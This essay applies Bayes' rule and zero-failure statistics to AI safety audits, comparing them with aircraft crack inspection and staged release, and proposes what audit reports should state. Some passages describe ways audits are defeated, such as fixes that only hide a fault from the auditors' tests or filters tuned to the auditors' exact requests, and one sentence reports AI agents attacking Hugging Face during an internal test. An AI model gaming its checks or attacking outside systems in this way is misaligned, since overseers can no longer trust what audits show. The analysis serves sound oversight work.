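A trial of an auditing firm measures the share of flawed models the firm catches and the share of sound models it wrongly flags. Anyone who also knows the chance that a model had a serious fault before the audit can calculate how likely a model that passes is to have one.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose 100 AI systems are awaiting release and 20 of them have a serious fault. The auditors catch 70 percent of such faults and wrongly fail 10 percent of sound systems. They fail 14 of the faulty systems and pass 6, and they fail 8 of the sound systems and pass 72. Of the 78 systems that pass, 6 are faulty, or about 8 percent. For someone who knows only that a system passed, the chance of a serious fault has dropped from 20 percent to about 8 percent.

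This is an example of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. In words, the chance of a fault after a pass is the share of all systems that are faulty and pass, divided by the share of all systems that pass. In symbols,

P(fault | pass) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the chance of a fault before the audit, d is the share of faulty systems that the auditors fail, and f is the share of sound systems that they fail.

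If the auditors catch only half the faulty systems, 10 of the 82 systems that pass are faulty, or about 12 percent. If they fail faulty systems no more often than sound ones, the chance that a passed system is faulty stays at 20 percent.

The table gives the chance of a serious fault after a pass, for auditors who wrongly fail 10 percent of sound systems.

| Chance before the audit | Auditors catch 30% | Catch 50% | Catch 70% | Catch 90% |
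|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 25% | 10% |

### Where the three numbers come from

An airline can estimate the chance of a crack from what it found in the same place on similar aircraft. AI developers release few models, each differs from the last, and outsiders don't hear about every fault. Any estimate of how likely an AI system was to have a fault before the audit is therefore mostly a judgement, and a developer and its critics will probably disagree about it.

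They can still agree on how much a pass should change the odds of a fault, which are the chance that there is one divided by the chance that there isn't. A pass multiplies these odds by (1 − d)/(1 − f). In the first example this is 0.3/0.9, or one third, so the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:12 (one faulty system for every twelve sound ones). The critic's odds also fall by two thirds, whatever they were before the audit.

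A trial that includes sound models can measure how often auditors wrongly fail them. This rate has little effect on how to read a pass. If it is 30 percent instead of 10, the chance of a fault after a pass rises only from 8 to 10 percent. The rate matters much more after a fail, because the same change lowers the chance of a fault from 64 to 37 percent.

The detection rate matters most, and the trials so far have been too small to estimate it precisely. Three of four human teams won the auditing game, which gives a confidence interval of 19 to 99 percent for their success rate. If a system has a 20 percent chance of a fault before the audit, and such a team wrongly fails 10 percent of sound systems, the chance of a fault after a pass could be anywhere from 0.3 to 18 percent.

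Even a large trial would measure detection only for the kinds of fault that somebody planted. Suppose half of the 20 faulty systems have faults of those kinds, and the auditors catch 70 percent of them. The other half have faults of kinds that no trial has covered, and the auditors catch 20 percent. Then 11 faulty systems pass, and a system that passes has a 13 percent chance of being faulty. Of the 11 missed faults, 8 are of the kinds that no trial has covered.

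The 20 percent figure is made up, and no trial can measure the real one, but a regulator has two partial substitutes. It can keep one kind of fault secret until the trial, to see how auditors handle something they haven't practised on. It can also list serious faults that came to light after release and check how many of the affected systems had passed. That list will always be incomplete, but an auditor who passed most of the systems on it would need to explain why.

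A published pass may also follow repairs. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors and developers to work together and have a chance to fix problems before the results are published. If the developer in the first example repairs all 14 faulty systems that failed, and the 8 sound systems that failed pass a second audit, all 100 systems will have passed and 6 will be faulty. If half of the repairs only stop the fault from appearing in the auditors' tests, 13 will be faulty.

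### What a second and third pass add

Three passes would be strong evidence if the audits were independent, but they are weaker evidence if the auditors share a blind spot. Suppose 4 of the 20 faulty systems have a kind of fault that no auditor looks for, and each audit catches 87.5 percent of the other 16. A single audit still catches 70 percent of the faulty systems.

| Passes | Chance of a fault if audits are independent | Chance if they share the blind spot |
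|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6.5% |

If the auditors have a blind spot, a system that has passed three audits is slightly more likely to be faulty than one that has passed two. By the third audit, nearly all the remaining faulty systems have faults that the auditors can't find, so a faulty system is more likely to pass than a sound one, which still has a 10 percent chance of failing by mistake. The money for a third audit would be better spent on one that uses a different method.

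A reader should also ask how many audits the developer commissioned. If the developer can try three independent auditors and publish only a pass, a faulty system has a 66 percent chance of getting at least one pass, and there is still a 14 percent chance that a system with a published pass is faulty.

### No failures in a thousand tests

Many audit reports will contain a result such as "1,000 requests, no harmful answers". If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when r is about 3/n, so the result supports a failure rate below 3/n at 95 percent confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report a series of more than 30 operations without a complication. The same arithmetic gives the 29 planted cracks, since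 3/29 is about 10 percent.

A thousand test answers with no failures support a failure rate below 0.3 percent, which still allows up to 3,000 harmful answers per million. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor needs about 30,000 tests without a failure.

The rule applies only to cases like those the auditor tested. A thousand rewordings of ten requests may provide little more evidence than ten tests. An attacker also chooses requests deliberately and keeps trying until one works, so a low average failure rate may not stop him. And if the auditor's scoring program recognises only 70 percent of harmful answers, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 3/(0.7n), or 0.43 percent for a thousand tests.

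*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several of these limits can exaggerate the risk. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests on each of ten equally common kinds of request and sees no failures. The limit for each kind is 3 percent, but it is very unlikely that all ten true rates are that high. Together, the 1,000 tests support an average rate below 0.3 percent. Someone worried about one kind of request still has to use 3 percent.

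### Three rules for release

The simplest rule a regulator or a board can use to decide when a system is ready is to allow release when there are no open findings, meaning problems that the auditors reported and the developer hasn't resolved. This rule is easy to understand and makes clear exactly what the developer must fix, but the easiest way to satisfy it is to hire an auditor who finds very little. A model can be released after a careless audit when a careful one would have found three serious problems and delayed it. The rule also gives the developer a reason to close findings with superficial fixes, such as a new policy document or a filter that blocks the auditor's exact requests.

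A regulator can deal with careless auditors by requiring a minimum measured detection rate. It might accept only firms that have shown they find at least 80 percent of planted faults of each serious kind, which takes finding 14 faults of each kind without a miss. Firms would then have a reason to get better at finding faults, and readers could use the measured rates in Bayes' rule. But the requirement applies to auditors, not to the system, so it can't justify a release by itself. Firms may also train for the kinds of fault the regulator tends to plant.

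For one passed audit to lower the chance of a fault from 20 percent to 1 percent, the auditors would have to catch about 96 percent of faults. Supporting that figure would require them to find more than 80 planted faults without missing any.

The third option is a safety case, the kind of written argument that engineers produced for the Nimrod. It breaks a broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a safety case for the claim that releasing a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That claim depends on two smaller ones: that the model wouldn't help attackers with conventional attacks even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. A safety case can cover dangers that no test measures, and a sceptical reader can point to the step she doubts.

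Small doubts about the parts of an argument add up. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of the argument with seven parts and found that 95 percent confidence in the whole required 99.3 percent confidence in each part. An engineer who is 95 percent sure of each part should be only about 70 percent sure of all seven. These figures assume that the parts are independent and that the argument fails if any part does. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim might help, but Barrett and colleagues think such high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially in judgements about the future.

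They propose having AI language models estimate the probabilities instead of a panel of human experts, so that others can reproduce the estimates more easily. The estimates would not necessarily be more accurate, since the models may share a mistaken belief. They also recommend, more convincingly, bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws in the argument. Such outsiders might have challenged the overconfidence behind the Nimrod's safety case.

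The three rules have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. A regulator could require that the auditors have a measured detection rate, that no serious finding is unresolved, and that the developer explain in a safety case why it may release the system despite what the auditors could not examine.

### Giving inspectors several chances

After an inspection, engineers must assume that the aircraft still has a crack just too small to detect reliably, according to the engineering bulletin *EN-SB-12-003*. They then calculate how long that crack would take to become dangerous and schedule the next inspection well before then. Under this approach, called damage tolerance, aviation regulators don't rely on a single passed inspection to show that an aircraft has no cracks. ARAC (2023), a committee that advises the FAA, says the intervals between inspections are meant to give a sufficiently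 high chance of finding damage before the structure becomes too weak.

The US Air Force's *MIL-STD-1530C*, which now has a newer edition, requires repeat inspections at or before half the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest detectable size to the critical one. If that growth takes 8,000 flights, inspectors must look at least every 4,000. They then get two chances to find the crack, though the second could come just before it reaches the critical size. If they have a 70 percent chance of finding it at each inspection and the inspections are independent, they will miss it both times in 9 percent of cases. With inspections every 2,000 flights, they get four chances and miss it every time in less than 1 percent of cases.

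Frequent checks can therefore make up for a weaker method. Four independent inspections that each find half the cracks will together find 94 percent, the same as two that each find three quarters. Fohrman, Gadwal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Damage Tolerance Analysis with Method-Specific Probability of Detection Data*, propose choosing methods and intervals together in this way. They say engineers commonly set intervals without allowing for differences in how well each method detects cracks.

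The calculation goes wrong if a crack doesn't grow steadily. Brewer (1994), in *Estimate of Probability of Crack Detection from Service Difficulty Report Data*, ran 10,000 simulations of a ten-inch stretch of fuselage seam where the glue had completely failed. For most of the seam's life, no cracks showed. Small cracks then grew slowly from several rivets, and once two had joined, the others soon joined too. At most inspections, inspectors would have had very little chance of finding anything, so an airline that counted every scheduled inspection as a real chance to find a crack would be badly overconfident.

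Something similar happened on an Aloha Airlines 737 in April 1988. Spencer writes that the glue in a seam failed, many nearby rivet holes cracked, and part of the structure gave way in flight. The FAA had already ordered eddy-current inspections of that row of rivets. Under the Air Force standard, inspections are no longer enough to protect safety once this kind of widespread cracking begins.

### Can staged release do the same for AI?

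In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first, watches for problems, and then lets in more people. Suppose 1,000 early users send 10 requests a day each, and the model does something harmful in response to one request in 10,000. In a week they will see about seven harmful answers. If the developer detects 30 percent of harmful answers, there is about a 12 percent chance of detecting none that week. Over two weeks, the chance falls below 2 percent.

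The developer can also borrow the assumption that a fault remains just below the level it could have detected. After a clean first week of 70,000 requests, the 3/n rule, adjusted for the weak monitoring, supports a failure rate below about 1 in 7,000. If the next stage has ten times as many users, the developer should plan for up to 100 harmful answers a week. If it couldn't tolerate that many, it should admit fewer users or improve the monitoring first. An FAA circular that ARAC quotes similarly lets an aircraft company use a simple analysis with cautious assumptions, or a more detailed one to justify a longer interval.

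This works for faults that cause small, visible harms before large ones, such as bad medical advice or buggy code. It works much less well for faults whose first failure is disastrous. If one user gets real help with a biological weapon, or a thief copies the model's weights, there may be no detectable early stage. Early users may also differ from later ones, since a developer is unlikely to include criminals in its trusted first group.

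Staged release also can't prevent harm that happens before the first stage, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. And each stage helps only if the developer can still withdraw the model, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

### What an audit report has to state

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to include the auditors' conclusions and reasoning, along with what they left out and why, for example because they ran out of time or the company refused access. That is sensible, but they don't ask for a measured detection rate, so a reader has to guess the most important number in the calculation. The table adds the detection rate and a few other details.

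| Item | What the report should state | How a reader can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The risks and the systems that the auditors examined | To decide which faults the pass concerns |
| Version | The exact model, filters, instructions and tools, and when the findings expire | To check that it is the system now in use |
| Hours | Person-hours spent on each risk | To compare the audit with the trial that measured the auditors' detection rate |
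| Access | What the auditors could see and change, and who selected the records | To judge what the developer could have hidden |
| Methods | The kinds of test, how many of each, and how many failures | To apply the 3/n rule |
| Measured detection | How many planted faults of each kind these auditors found, and how many sound models they wrongly flagged | To fill in d and f |
| Repairs and other audits | What the developer fixed before the report, who retested it, and any other audits it commissioned | To allow for superficial repairs and unpublished fails |
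| Not examined | Each risk, system or record left out, with the reason | To see where the pass is no evidence at all |

The detection rate should come from a trial with hours, tools and access similar to those of the audit. A firm that found 70 percent of planted faults in 160 hours with access to a model's internals may find far fewer in 20 hours of chatting with the model.

Most of this could appear in a public summary without revealing trade secrets, and Brundage and colleagues suggest having the auditor confirm that the summary is fair. If a report gives no detection rate, a cautious reader can use the 30 percent column of the first table, where a pass lowers the chance of a serious fault only from 20 percent to 16 percent. A pass is no reason to lower the estimate for a fault in a part of the system that nobody examined.
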